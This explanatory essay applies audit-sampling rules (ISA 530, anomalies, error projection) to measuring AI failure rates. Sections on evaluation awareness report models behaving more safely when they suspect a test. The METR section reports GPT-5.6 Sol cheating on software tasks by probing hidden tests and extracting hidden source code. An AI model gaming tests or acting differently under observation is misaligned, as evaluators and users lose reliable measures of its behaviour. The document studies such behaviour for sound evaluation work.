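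Real conversations are not a random sample if someone chose them for their results. OpenAI also keeps a set of production prompts selected because they made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The random sample predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, while the selected prompts did so in 7, about as often as chance.

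A random sample from the wrong population does somewhat better. WildChat is a public dataset of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. According to OpenAI, they came from people who received free access to ChatGPT models in return for letting others publish their chats. Williams and colleagues drew 100,000 of these conversations at random and had each of three newer models write the last reply. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. They were right about which of two models was safer 63.9 percent of the time. Testers without access to a company's logs could still use such data to tell common failures from rare ones.

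The largest error in the study came from not meeting the third condition, that the system be the same. GPT-5.4 used its browser as a calculator 21 times as often as forecast. To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own past conversations. This kept the model and conversations the same as in real use, so any difference in rates had to come from the test setup. Most of the worst errors came from the setup. With a perfect copy of the real setup, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the software they used to generate the replies, which differed from the software that serves customers, and say they have since fixed the problem.

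Tools make an exact copy harder, because a test can't let an unreleased model edit live files or send real messages. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own employees, the researchers used another language model to imitate the tools' responses. When a third model tried to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the imitation only 11.6 percent of the time at first. That rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, after the imitator received the original session, the matching code, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only network access. The same problem arises if the retailer's tester connects the chatbot to an empty order database or leaves out the filter that checks replies, because the failure rate then describes a system that no customer uses.

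### How a grader's mistakes distort a low rate

Suppose a chatbot fails in 0.5 percent of a million conversations, which is 5,000 failures, and a grader reviews all of them, so that there is no sampling error at all. The result depends heavily on which mistakes the grader makes:

| Grader | Failures flagged | Good conversations flagged | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 5,000 | 0 | 0.500% |
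| Misses 30% of failures | 3,500 | 0 | 0.350% |
| Wrongly flags 1% of good conversations | 5,000 | 9,950 | 1.495% |
| Does both | 3,500 | 9,950 | 1.345% |

Wrongly flagging 1 percent of good conversations distorts the measured failure rate far more here than missing 30 percent of failures, because there are 199 good conversations for every bad one. When a grader does both, the measured rate is almost three times the true rate, and 74 percent of the flagged conversations are fine. With a limit of 1 percent, the owner would reject a chatbot whose true failure rate is half the limit.

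The two faults cancel out when the true rate is about 3.2 percent, and above that the grader understates the rate instead of overstating it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes this break-even point for AI labelling of online content. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security holes in add-on skills for AI agents, had a failure rate close to its classifier's break-even point. The classifier caught 82.5 percent of the vulnerable skills and wrongly flagged 5.8 percent of the safe ones, and correcting for these errors moved the estimate only from 26.1 to 26.5 percent. If only 0.5 percent of the skills had been vulnerable, the same classifier would have reported about 6.2 percent.

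The correction has a simple formula, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out as the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Sensitivity is the share of failures that the grader catches, here 0.70, and specificity is the share of good conversations that it passes, here 0.99:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a measured rate of 1.345 percent, this gives 0.00345 / 0.69, which is 0.5 percent. In practice the tester has to estimate both error rates by having people check some of the grader's work, and when failures are rare, small mistakes in these estimates can change the corrected rate a great deal. Suppose people check 1,000 good conversations and find that the grader flagged ten. The true share of wrong flags could be anywhere between about 0.5 and 1.8 percent. At 0.5 percent, the corrected failure rate would be 1.2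 percent, and at 1.8 percent it would be negative. A thousand checked conversations are therefore too few to show whether the chatbot meets a limit of 1 percent. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable for weak graders, because the denominator is then close to zero.

It is usually better to have people review every flagged conversation to remove the false flags, and then review a random sample of the unflagged ones. In the example, 1,500 failures remain among 986,550 unflagged conversations, so a reviewer would have to read about 2,000 of those conversations to expect to find three failures.

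A grader's error rates may also differ between one set of conversations and another. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) sent harmful requests to 35 models and scored the answers with both a keyword search and a language-model grader. On the original requests, the two methods agreed almost perfectly, and both put compliance at 18 percent. When the requests included a statement that the situation was real, compliance was 17.3 percent by keyword search but 12.2 percent by the language-model grader. Comparing the two methods on the original requests alone would not have revealed this difference. Grader errors could also go unnoticed in the OpenAI forecasts, because the same grader scored the replies before and after release. If a tenth of its flags were wrong both times, the forecast would still look accurate.

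A grader that misses failures can also produce a result of zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports on AI agents that handled customer transactions and finds that the automated judge caught only about one in five of the patterns of failure. On one dataset the judge flagged nothing, and without human checks such a result puts no limit on the true failure rate. Even if the judge were known to catch one in five failures, 300 conversations without a flag would support an upper bound of 5 percent, compared with 1 percent for a judge that catches every failure.

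### When the system behaves differently under test

An auditor's presence doesn't change the invoices, but it may make a clerk sign more carefully. A language model may similarly respond to signs that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If it is more careful in tests, its test failure rate will understate its failure rate in real use.

Models can often tell a test from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The models rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one 76 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Williams and colleagues found a clearer separation with GPT-5.2, which classified as tests at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts from each group of standard tests and 5.4 percent of those from real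 traffic. Much of this came from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py.

The evidence conflicts on whether models act on this. In the experiment by Nayan and colleagues, telling the models that a grader would assess the response lowered compliance with harmful requests from 18.0 to 13.2 percent. Telling them that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2 percent, so the models did not simply behave better when a test was announced. In a separate test, one model refused outright 16.5 percent of requests presented as real and 10.7 percent of the same requests presented as hypothetical.

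A speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment that Anthropic reported on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers weakened internal signals that they associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more, as one would expect if some of its good behaviour had depended on suspecting a test.

By contrast, *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models showed a compliance gap of more than 1 percent. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments with mixed results. In one, adding or removing remarks about testing in a model's written reasoning changed how often it acted covertly. In another, on open-weight models, which anyone can download, the same kind of change had at most small effects on the answers.

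Even if suspecting a test makes a model act more safely, the suspicion may not change the measured failure rate much. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots on hazardous tasks in simulation. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39 percent of the others. If it had suspected a test in half of its episodes, and the suspicion explained the whole difference, the measured rate would have been 31.5 percent instead of 39. The suspicion may explain less than that, since the danger may also be easier to see in tasks that look like tests. In one episode the model reasoned that it was probably in a simulated test and that it might be right to refuse, but it still carried out the instruction.

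A tester can't apply a standard correction for a model's awareness that it is being tested, because the effect can go in both directions. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B's rate of complying with requests was 24 to 46 percentage points higher when it reasoned that they were testing its abilities than when it reasoned that they were testing its limits.

Searching the model's reasoning for remarks about tests is the easiest check, but finding none proves little. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six open-weight models. In each, internal activity differed measurably between test prompts and ordinary conversation, yet at least 93.9 percent of answers contained no sign of awareness. The strength of the internal signal hardly predicted which answers would mention a test. Frequent remarks are more informative. The paper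 cites an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model had mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

Sampling from a log avoids the problem for past use, and replaying logged conversations through a new model reduces it. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rewrite replies in its own past conversations, it classified 5.1 percent of the results as tests, close to the 5.4 percent for real traffic. This is the most favourable case, because GPT-5.2 had also written the earlier replies in each conversation. Li and colleagues found that transcripts kept recognisable traces of the model that first wrote them, even after another model had regenerated the last nine messages. They recommend using conversations from the same family of models. A retailer that switches to another company's model and tests it on old chats may therefore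 be giving the new model a clue that it is being tested, which real customer conversations would not contain.

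## What makes a failure an anomaly

When a random sample contains a failure, the tester normally counts it, however odd it looks. Developers often object. If a chatbot wrongly promises a customer €1,500, its developer may say that nobody else would phrase a question that way, or that the chatbot answered correctly when an engineer repeated the question. Companies give auditors similar explanations for errors in their books. Under ISA 530, the auditor can leave an error out of the projection only after meeting a very high standard of proof that it is an anomaly.

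### The rule in ISA 530

The Irish edition of ISA 530 from IAASA and the British one from the FRC, the UK's audit regulator, both require an anomaly to be "demonstrably not representative" of the errors in the population. Paragraph 13 requires the auditor to obtain a high degree of certainty about this by performing additional procedures that produce enough evidence that the error "does not affect the remainder of the population".

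The auditor already investigates the nature and cause of every error in the sample, so a convincing account of how an error happened is not enough to treat it as an anomaly. The auditor has to perform additional procedures that examine the rest of the population.

Suppose a sampled invoice has the wrong exchange rate because a clerk typed the rate by hand during a network failure. To treat the error as an anomaly, the auditor would have to establish from the system's records that the network failed only once that year, list the invoices with rates typed by hand during the failure, and check them all. If the records show a second failure, the auditor has to check the hand-typed rates from that one too, or else project the error like any other.

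An auditor who has shown that an error is an anomaly may leave it out of the projection, but still has to add its amount to the total unless the company corrects it. In the PCAOB's example, a sample of 50 of 1,000 items contained $3,000 of overstatements, which projected to $60,000. If the auditor showed that $2,000 of the $3,000 came from one anomalous invoice, then under ISA 530 the other $1,000 would project to $20,000, and adding the $2,000 would give a best estimate of $22,000. With a tolerable misstatement of $50,000, treating the invoice as an anomaly would lower the estimate from above the limit to well below it.

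In a pass/fail test, adding the anomaly back makes almost no difference. One failure among 300 sampled conversations projects to about 3,300 failures in a log of a million, but an anomaly that is added back counts as only one. ISA 530 also gives less guidance on pass/fail tests. Paragraph 13 covers both deviations and misstatements, but the passage on excluding anomalies from the projection mentions only misstatements. A tester who excludes a failure from an AI failure rate should therefore report it next to the rate, so that readers can include it if they disagree.

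### Why the board kept the strict wording

The current text of ISA 530 dates from a project to rewrite all the international standards more clearly. The IAASB published a draft in July 2007 and received 44 comment letters. *Basis for Conclusions* (2008), written by the IAASB's staff, describes the objections and the board's replies.

The previous standard only described what auditors do about anomalies, and the draft turned that description into requirements. Many respondents supported this, but one thought it unnecessary because another standard, ISA 450, already covered the matter implicitly. The board disagreed because, without explicit requirements, auditors might wrongly dismiss errors as anomalies.

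Other respondents called the phrases "extremely rare circumstances" and "high degree of certainty" excessive. The board replied that an anomaly should be extremely rare because by definition it results from an event or set of circumstances that does not recur. It kept "high degree of certainty", which was already in the previous standard, because the phrase conveys how much work an auditor must do to justify the conclusion.

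The reply about rarity is not entirely convincing. The definition in ISA 530 does not mention one-off events, which are common in a large company. A year with 20,000 invoices may include dozens of them, such as a spilled coffee or a mistake on a clerk's first day. Proof that a particular mishap affected no other invoices is much rarer, and the board's wording makes more sense as a comment on that proof. Whether an auditor should leave out even a proven one-off is a separate dispute.

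The draft also included a caution that the smaller the sample, the harder it is for the auditor to be certain that an error is an anomaly. The board deleted it because readers might conclude that a larger sample makes an error easier to explain away. A larger sample does lower the upper bound on the failure rate, from 7.9 percent for one failure in 60 conversations to about 0.16 percent for one in 3,000. But 2,999 clean conversations show only that failures are uncommon, not that the one failure is unlike any others in the log, so the tester is no closer to proving an anomaly.

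### The American standards

AS 2315 has no exception for anomalies. The PCAOB has the auditor project misstatements and also consider their nature and cause, such as a misunderstood instruction or carelessness. In the example with the $2,000 invoice, an auditor of a listed American company would still project $60,000. An unusual cause might lead to more tests, but it would not reduce the projection.

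Audits of other American companies follow AU-C 530, a standard from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). It probably has no exception for anomalies either. The draft was meant to bring the American rules closer to ISA 530, but the board that wrote it said it did not significantly change the older American standard, from which AS 2315 also descends (Journal of Accountancy's *Auditing*, 2009). O'Reilly's *AU 350*, a reference chapter for practitioners, describes the final version similarly. Both accounts are brief, but a new way to leave errors out of the projection would have been a significant change.

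The AICPA's guidance also leaves little room for anomalies. According to *Characteristics of Audit Sampling* (AICPA, 2017), a chapter of its sampling guide, "representative" describes the whole sample, not the individual items in it. The auditor expects the sample to match the population in how often errors occur, but not in what the errors are like. An error with an unusual cause may therefore still indicate that the population contains other unusual errors. For example, if a flooded office caused one sampled error, the auditor should expect errors with other odd causes among the unexamined items. ISA 530's definition of an anomaly instead depends on whether a single error is representative.

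### Failures that resemble anomalies

Under ISA 530, an anomaly must be unlike the other errors in the population. Many failures that people call anomalies would not meet this test, and most of the usual explanations don't address whether the failure differs from the other errors.

Rarity alone does not make a failure an anomaly, because a random sample picks up rare failures in proportion to how often they occur. If 3,300 of a million conversations go wrong, a sample of 300 will contain about one of them on average. A failure that happened only once in the million would have a 0.03 percent chance of being in the sample, so a tester who finds a failure should suspect that there are more.

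A severe failure can dominate the projection, as the €1,500 promise did, but that doesn't make it an anomaly, because the size of an error doesn't show whether the population contains others like it. The retailer could have treated large promises as auditors treat large invoices, by searching the log for every promise above €1,000, having people read all those conversations, and sampling only the rest. The €1,500 promise would then have needed no projection, because the search would have covered every promise of that size.

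Knowing the cause of a failure often shows that it is not an anomaly. Suppose an invoice went out unsigned because the manager was on leave. If the leave lasted three weeks, every invoice from those weeks is suspect. If a chatbot quoted an old refund policy because its search tool returned an outdated document, it may have done the same whenever the tool returned that document. Showing that a cause affected only a defined part of the population takes further evidence.

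Fixing a failure doesn't change the failure rate for the period before the fix, though developers often regard a fixed failure as closed. If an engineer removes the outdated document on April 2, the chatbot's failure rate for March stays the same. Likewise, correcting one sampled invoice doesn't correct the errors in the other invoices it represents. From April 2, the retailer has a new version of the system, and the tester needs a new sample to measure its failure rate. Removing the failure from the March results and using the rest to forecast April's rate assumes that the fix works and broke nothing else. Asking the chatbot the failed question again tests only whether the fix works for that question.

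Some apparent failures turn out to be passes. A reviewer may mark a refund offer as excluded and then find a policy clause that allows it. That conversation stays in the sample as a pass, whereas an anomaly is a real error that the auditor still has to report. Under ISA 530, the evaluation should include "all, and only" the relevant cases. A tester who rereads only the failures can find false alarms but not missed failures, so every correction will lower the failure rate. If a second reading clears one of the two failures in the sample of 300, the tester should also reread at least a random selection of the 298 passes.

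### A failure that does not come back

If a chatbot answers correctly when the tester repeats a question, that does not undo the original failure, because the retest is a new conversation and the customer in the log still got the wrong answer. The tester may nevertheless write off the failure as a glitch. Auditors are less likely to make this mistake with an unsigned invoice, which is still unsigned when they look at it again.

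A few clean re-runs are also weak evidence about how often the question goes wrong. If it fails in 1 percent of runs, the chance that ten re-runs are all clean is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that it fails in fewer than 1 percent of runs, the tester needs 299 clean runs, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just below 5 percent. For other rates, the figures are as follows:

| Chance of failure per run | Chance that ten re-runs are all clean | Clean runs needed to rule out this rate or higher |
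|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 20% | 11% | 14 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 |

Ten clean re-runs of a question can rule out a failure rate of about 50 percent, but not one of 20 percent.

Suppose every conversation with the chatbot has the same 1 percent chance of going wrong, whatever the customer asks. A log of a million conversations will contain about 10,000 failures, all due to randomness in how the model chooses its words. If a tester re-runs each sampled failure ten times and counts only those that recur, the tester will discard about 90 percent of them and report a failure rate of about 0.1 percent. These failures are hard to reproduce, but each one is representative of the others.

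Re-running a failed question still helps the tester find out what kind of failure it is. If the question fails in nine of ten re-runs, the tester can give the engineers a bug they can reproduce. If it fails in none, the conditions may have been different the first time. For example, the order database may have been down, or the tester may have left an earlier message from the conversation out of the re-runs. Even if the tester works out what was different, the original failure stays in the count, because other customers may have met the same conditions.

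### How much a dismissed failure changes the result

The chatbot in the sample of 300 conversations had two failures and did not meet its limit of 1 percent. If the tester dismisses one or both failures, the results change as follows:

| Failures counted | Best estimate for a million conversations | Upper bound with 300 conversations | Conversations needed for an upper bound of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
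| 2 | 6,700 | 2.1% | 630 |
| 1 | 3,300 | 1.6% | 475 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.0% | 300 |

The chatbot passes only if the tester dismisses both failures. If both count, the tester would have to review 330 more conversations, for a total of 630, and find no further failures for the chatbot to pass. Dismissing both failures has the same effect as those 330 clean conversations, so the evidence that both are anomalies should be at least as convincing as the conversations would have been.

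If a tester regularly dismisses failures, a chatbot that fails too often is more likely to pass. With a sample of 300 and no dismissals, a chatbot that fails in exactly 1 percent of conversations will pass about 5 percent of the time. If the tester always finds a reason to dismiss up to two failures, that chatbot will pass 42 percent of the time. With the same dismissals, a chatbot that fails in 2 percent of conversations, twice the limit, will pass 6 percent of the time instead of 0.2 percent.

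This can happen even if everyone is honest. Developers look for unusual features in the conversations that failed, and rarely in those that passed. A customer's message that mixes two languages may look like the obvious explanation for a failure until someone checks how many successful conversations also mix languages.

### Results that are hard to score

Sometimes people agree about what a system did but disagree about how to score it. Under the ISA 530 rules for voided cheques and lost documents, the auditor either replaces an item or counts it as an error. No rule lets the auditor drop an item from the sample without replacing it.

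AI testers face a similar problem when a model cheats. In June 2026, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published an attempt to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The tests consist of software tasks, and METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. In some tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol put code into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The time horizon depended on how it scored these runs:

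| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval | Closest equivalent in ISA 530 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | An item the auditor can't test |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | None |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | An item without an error |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. METR did not consider any of them a robust measurement.

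METR's standard method is to count runs in which the model cheated as failures. Auditors treat an invoice similarly when the company has lost its documents. In both cases there is no evidence that the payment or solution was proper. The comparison is not exact, because the company may still have paid the invoice correctly, whereas METR knows that the model cheated.

Leaving the runs out treats the tasks as if they did not apply, but without replacing them. A voided cheque gives the auditor nothing to test, but these tasks were valid and the model attempted them. A task with a faulty answer key would be closer to the voided cheque. Leaving the runs out also left METR with no data for several of its informative long tasks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, METR designed only five of its 228 tasks to take 16 hours or more. With the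 runs left out, the upper end of the interval was 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

A model that finds the expected answer in hidden source code hasn't done the work that would take a person days or weeks. Counting such runs as successes would make sense only if the question were whether the model can get a task marked as complete by any means.

In an audit, counting a doubtful item as an error is the cautious choice, because auditors worry most about mistaking a bad control for a good one. It is also cautious for a customer who wants to know whether GPT-5.6 Sol can be trusted with a week's programming. But METR also uses its results to assess whether a model could fully automate AI research, and underestimating the model is the worse mistake there. Counting cheating as failure gives the lowest of the three figures, so it is the least cautious choice for that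 assessment. Testers therefore need to decide which mistake would be worse before they choose a scoring rule.

METR relied partly on other evidence to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. Benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities led it to believe that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. Auditors also turn to other evidence when a sample doesn't settle a question, but they would ask how independent it is. OpenAI supplied the benchmark scores, and its communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions or tone.

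Testers can leave a doubtful result unsettled if counting all such results as failures would not change the conclusion. The PCAOB lets auditors treat missing items in tests of amounts the same way. Suppose a sample of 300 conversations contains two clear failures and three conversations on which the reviewers disagree. The upper bound on the failure rate is 2.1 percent if all three are passes and 3.5 percent if all three are failures. The dispute needs settling if the owner's limit is 3 percent, but not if it is 5 percent.

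The PCAOB also has the auditor consider why an item could not be examined, because missing documents may raise doubts about management's integrity. A cheating run likewise deserves attention apart from its effect on the time horizon. In a test of whether a model follows rules, the same run would be a failure, and METR listed cheating and concealing misbehaviour among the undesirable tendencies of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. If the instructions leave it unclear whether a method is allowed, a run that used it may not have been cheating.

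## Whether leaving unusual errors out of the projection is sound

To leave an error out of the projection under ISA 530, an auditor must prove that it affects no other item. But a projection estimates all the errors in the population, including kinds that the sample missed. An auditor may therefore prove that an error is unique and still be wrong to leave it out. Accounting researchers have argued about this since 1986, and the arithmetic mostly supports projecting every error.

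### An urn with one red cube

Burgstahler and Jiambalvo (1986) make the case against isolation in *Sample error characteristics and projection of error to audit populations*. In Hendriks and colleagues' summary, an urn contains black balls for correct items and red balls for errors. The auditor draws some balls, putting each one back, and estimates that the urn has the same share of red balls as the sample.

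Suppose the urn holds 10,000 objects, and 100 draws produce 96 black balls, three red balls and one red cube. The auditor can treat the cube in two ways:

- Project everything. Four red objects in 100 draws give 10,000 × 4/100 = 400 red objects in the urn.
- Isolate the cube. The auditor assumes that there is only one cube and projects the three red balls to the other 9,999 objects, using the other 99 draws. This gives 1 + 9,999 × 3/99 = 304.

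The lower estimate is right only if the urn contains no other odd red shapes, such as cones or discs. The argument against assuming this has three premises.

All audit sampling, whether statistical or not, treats the items as homogeneous, meaning that examining some of them helps the auditor draw conclusions about the rest. An auditor who leaves one unusual error out of the projection from a sample of 100 drops this assumption for that item while still relying on it for the other 99.

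The second premise is that auditors can seldom rule out other unique errors. Showing that the urn holds only one cube does not rule out cones. Finding the cube suggests that there are other odd shapes. If the cube were the only odd shape, 100 draws would include it about 1 percent of the time. If the urn held 100 odd red shapes, all different, 100 draws would include exactly one of them about 37 percent of the time.

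The key premise is that no two errors are truly identical, because each has some unique characteristic. An auditor who looks closely enough can therefore find a reason to treat any red ball as a cube. The estimate falls with each error that the auditor isolates:

| Errors isolated | Estimated red objects in the urn |
|---|---|
| 0 | 400 |
| 1 | 304 |
| 2 | 206 |
| 3 | 106 |
| 4 | 4 |

Any two errors differ in some way, but not every difference makes an error unusual. Two unsigned invoices differ in date and amount, and nobody would call either one unique for that reason. Auditors who leave out unusual errors therefore need a way to tell which differences matter, and they have to make that judgment after seeing the errors, when a lower estimate may be welcome. Projection doesn't require this judgment, since it counts every error, however it differs from the others.

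Burgstahler and Jiambalvo concluded that isolation leads auditors to systematically underestimate errors and to accept too many bad accounts. Hendriks and colleagues point out that the urn supports only the first conclusion. How often auditors would accept a bad account depends on how they use the estimate.

### When a biased estimate is closer

Wheeler, Dusenbury and Reimers (1997) replied that an estimate that is too low on average can still be more precise, under certain assumptions about sample sizes and how often errors occur. Projecting every error is unbiased, so the estimates would average out to the true number over many samples. But an auditor has only one sample, and a single cube changes the estimate by about 100 objects. Leaving out errors "known not to recur" makes the estimate too low on average, but it varies less from sample to sample.

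The usual way to weigh these effects is the mean squared error, which is the square of the bias plus the variance. Wheeler and colleagues used simulations to find the sample sizes and error frequencies at which the biased estimate does better. For the urn, a formula is enough. Let *a* be the share of red balls, *b* the share of odd red shapes and *n* the number of draws. Projecting everything has no bias and a variance of (*a* + *b*)(1 − *a* − *b*)/*n*. Projecting only the red balls has a bias of *b* and a variance of *a*(1 − *a*)/*n*. The second method has the smaller mean squared error when

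*b* < (1 − 2*a*)/(*n* + 1)

In other words, isolation helps if a sample would contain fewer than about one odd error on average. With 3 percent red balls and 100 draws, the limit is 93 odd shapes among the 10,000 objects. The table gives the typical error of each method, which is the square root of the mean squared error, for an urn with 300 red balls:

| Odd red shapes in the urn | Typical error if the auditor projects everything | Typical error if the auditor leaves out odd shapes |
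|---|---|---|
| 10 | 173 | 171 |
| 50 | 184 | 178 |
| 100 | 196 | 198 |
| 300 | 237 | 345 |

Wheeler and colleagues are right that isolation can give a closer estimate. But in this urn it never reduces the typical error by more than about 3 percent, and with 300 odd shapes it increases that error by almost half. The auditor doesn't know how many odd shapes the urn holds, and the best evidence is the sample. One odd shape in 100 draws suggests about 100 in the urn, slightly more than the limit of 93.

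The gain is larger when ordinary errors are rarer, but the extreme case shows why mean squared error is a poor guide for auditors. If the urn has only odd shapes, an auditor who isolates them all will always give an estimate close to zero. By mean squared error, that beats projection whenever fewer than 99 of the 10,000 objects are red, yet the auditor could have given the same answer without drawing anything. The measure also treats an estimate 100 too low the same as one 100 too high, while auditors worry more about missing errors than about overstating them.

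Isolation may still be justified when the auditor has outside evidence that odd errors are few, such as a complete check of a similar account. Wheeler and colleagues claim only that isolation is appropriate under specific conditions, and an auditor can't establish from the odd errors in the sample that those conditions hold.

### How isolation gives a bad account a second chance

Hendriks and colleagues took up the question in 2004 because the Netherlands Court of Audit had a long-standing dispute with the audit departments of several ministries over isolating and correcting errors. In their example of a €1 million account, one wrong euro in a sample of 100 puts the upper bound on the error at €47,500, above the €40,000 limit.

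Suppose, however, that the error could occur only in personnel costs, which make up €200,000 of the account and 20 of the sampled euros. The auditor examines all the personnel costs and finds a total error of €5,000. The other €800,000 is for materials, and the 80 euros sampled from it are all correct, so the upper bound on the error in materials is 3 × €10,000, or €30,000. The combined bound is €35,000, and the auditor approves the account.

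This procedure gives an account with too many errors another way to pass, even though each step looks reasonable. Such an account can pass by luck if the sample happens to contain no errors, and the auditor sets the sample size to keep that risk at 5 percent or less. With isolation, it can also pass if the sample contains errors but the auditor can confine them to small enough parts of the account. The total risk can then exceed 5 percent, and Hendriks and colleagues set out to find by how much.

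They modelled an account in which 5 percent of the money is wrong and the limit is 4 percent, so any approval is a mistake. The account consists of equal strata with the same share of errors, and the auditor can't correct any of them. The auditor samples about 120 euros, enough to tolerate one error under the ordinary rule. If the sample contains an error from a stratum, the auditor examines that whole stratum, then adds the exact amount of error found to an upper bound on the error in the remaining strata.

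| Strata | Euros sampled per stratum | Chance of wrongful approval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 0.2% |
| 6 | 20 | 2.5% |
| 7 | 17 | 11.5% |
| 11 | 11 | 22.8% |
| 14 | 9 | 36.3% |
| 17 | 7 | 59.1% |

The risk of wrongly approving the account rises unevenly because the auditor can isolate only whole strata. At 19 strata, it is 46.8 percent. If the auditor projected every error from the same sample of about 120 euros, it would be less than 2 percent.

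An example with 17 strata shows how the procedure fails. In a €1 million account, each stratum holds about €58,800, of which €2,940 is wrong. A sample of seven euros from a stratum contains an error about 30 percent of the time, so the samples typically find errors in five of the 17 strata. The auditor examines those five completely and finds €14,700 of errors. The 84 euros sampled from the other twelve are all correct, so the auditor sets the upper bound on their total error at three times the sampling interval of €8,400, or €25,200. The total is €39,900, just under the limit. The account contains €50,000 of errors, of which €35,300 are in the twelve strata where the samples found none.

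Those strata look clean because the auditor sorted them after seeing the results. A factor of three is valid for an error-free sample from a group the auditor chose beforehand. Here the auditor removed every stratum with an error and applied the factor to the rest. A fresh sample of 119 euros from the twelve strata would contain at least one error 99.8 percent of the time.

In this model, the auditor is right that each error concerns only its own stratum, and checks that whole stratum. The account still passes because other strata have errors of their own, like the cones and discs in the urn. The model supports Burgstahler and Jiambalvo's second conclusion, that isolation can lead auditors to accept too many bad accounts.

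### The extreme case and the safe one

An auditor might judge every error so unusual that no others like it could exist. Hendriks and colleagues model this case with 1,000 strata of €1,000 each and a sample of 100 euros. In this model, the auditor is almost certain to approve an account with up to 11 percent of its money wrong, and the risk of approval falls below 5 percent only when more than 24.4 percent is wrong.

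At an 11 percent error rate, a typical sample contains 11 wrong euros. The auditor examines the 11 strata they came from and finds €110 of errors in each, or €1,210 in all. The auditor then treats the other 89 euros as an error-free sample from the remaining €989,000, which gives an upper bound of about €33,300 on the errors there. The combined figure is about €34,500, but the real errors total €110,000.

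At the other extreme, the smallest sample that can support approval is safe if the auditor can't correct errors. For a limit of 4 percent, that sample is 75 euros (3 divided by 0.04). With no errors in the sample, the upper bound already equals the limit, so adding an isolated error of any size puts the total over it. Isolating an error therefore can't get the account approved, and the risk stays within 5 percent.

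With two strata fixed in advance, the risk stays within 5 percent for samples of up to 150 euros. The example of personnel and materials would therefore be sound if the auditor had separated the two before sampling. With many strata, taking more than the minimum sample raises the risk, because the extra euros lower the bound and leave room for isolated errors. With 17 strata, for example, the risk under this procedure is lower for a sample of 75 euros than for one of 119.

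The minimum sample is no longer safe if the auditor can correct errors, since a corrected stratum adds nothing to the total error. Hendriks and colleagues chose the error rate so that correcting one stratum would still leave errors of 4 percent of the account. With the minimum sample and between 3 and 19 strata, the auditor wrongly approved the account 11 to 18 percent of the time. With a sample of about 100 euros, the risk was 3 to 7 percent, because a larger sample is more likely to find errors in several strata.

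These figures show what can happen, not how often auditors approve bad accounts. Hendriks and colleagues were looking for cases in which the risk greatly exceeded 5 percent, and they describe strata of equal size with equal error rates as apparently the worst case. They had only a week, treated each euro as either entirely right or entirely wrong, and left open whether their model reflects common practice. They also assumed that the strata existed before sampling, because they found no general way to model an auditor who draws the boundaries afterwards. The risk in practice may be lower than in the model if auditors rarely isolate errors, or higher if they define a convenient stratum around each error.

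Hendriks and colleagues called for reconsidering the rules on isolation in ISA 530 as they stood in 2004. The current text, which dates from the later rewriting, requires auditors to have a high degree of certainty about each anomaly. This should prevent the extreme case, since no auditor could plausibly prove that 11 errors in a sample of 100 were all unique. It protects less well against the problem with 17 strata, where the auditor's claim about each error is true.

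### Errors of kinds that the sample missed

If odd errors suggest that there are other odd errors, an auditor may want to know how many. A simple statistical tool for this is the Good–Turing estimate, which gives the chance that the next item drawn will be of a kind not yet seen. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), a paper on why language models invent facts, defines it as the fraction of the sample made up of elements that appear exactly once.

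If one item is removed at random from a random sample of 100, the chance that its kind doesn't appear among the other 99 is the number of kinds seen exactly once in the sample, divided by 100. Since the order of a random sample doesn't matter, this is also the chance that the last item drawn was of a new kind, and the chance for the next item should be about the same.

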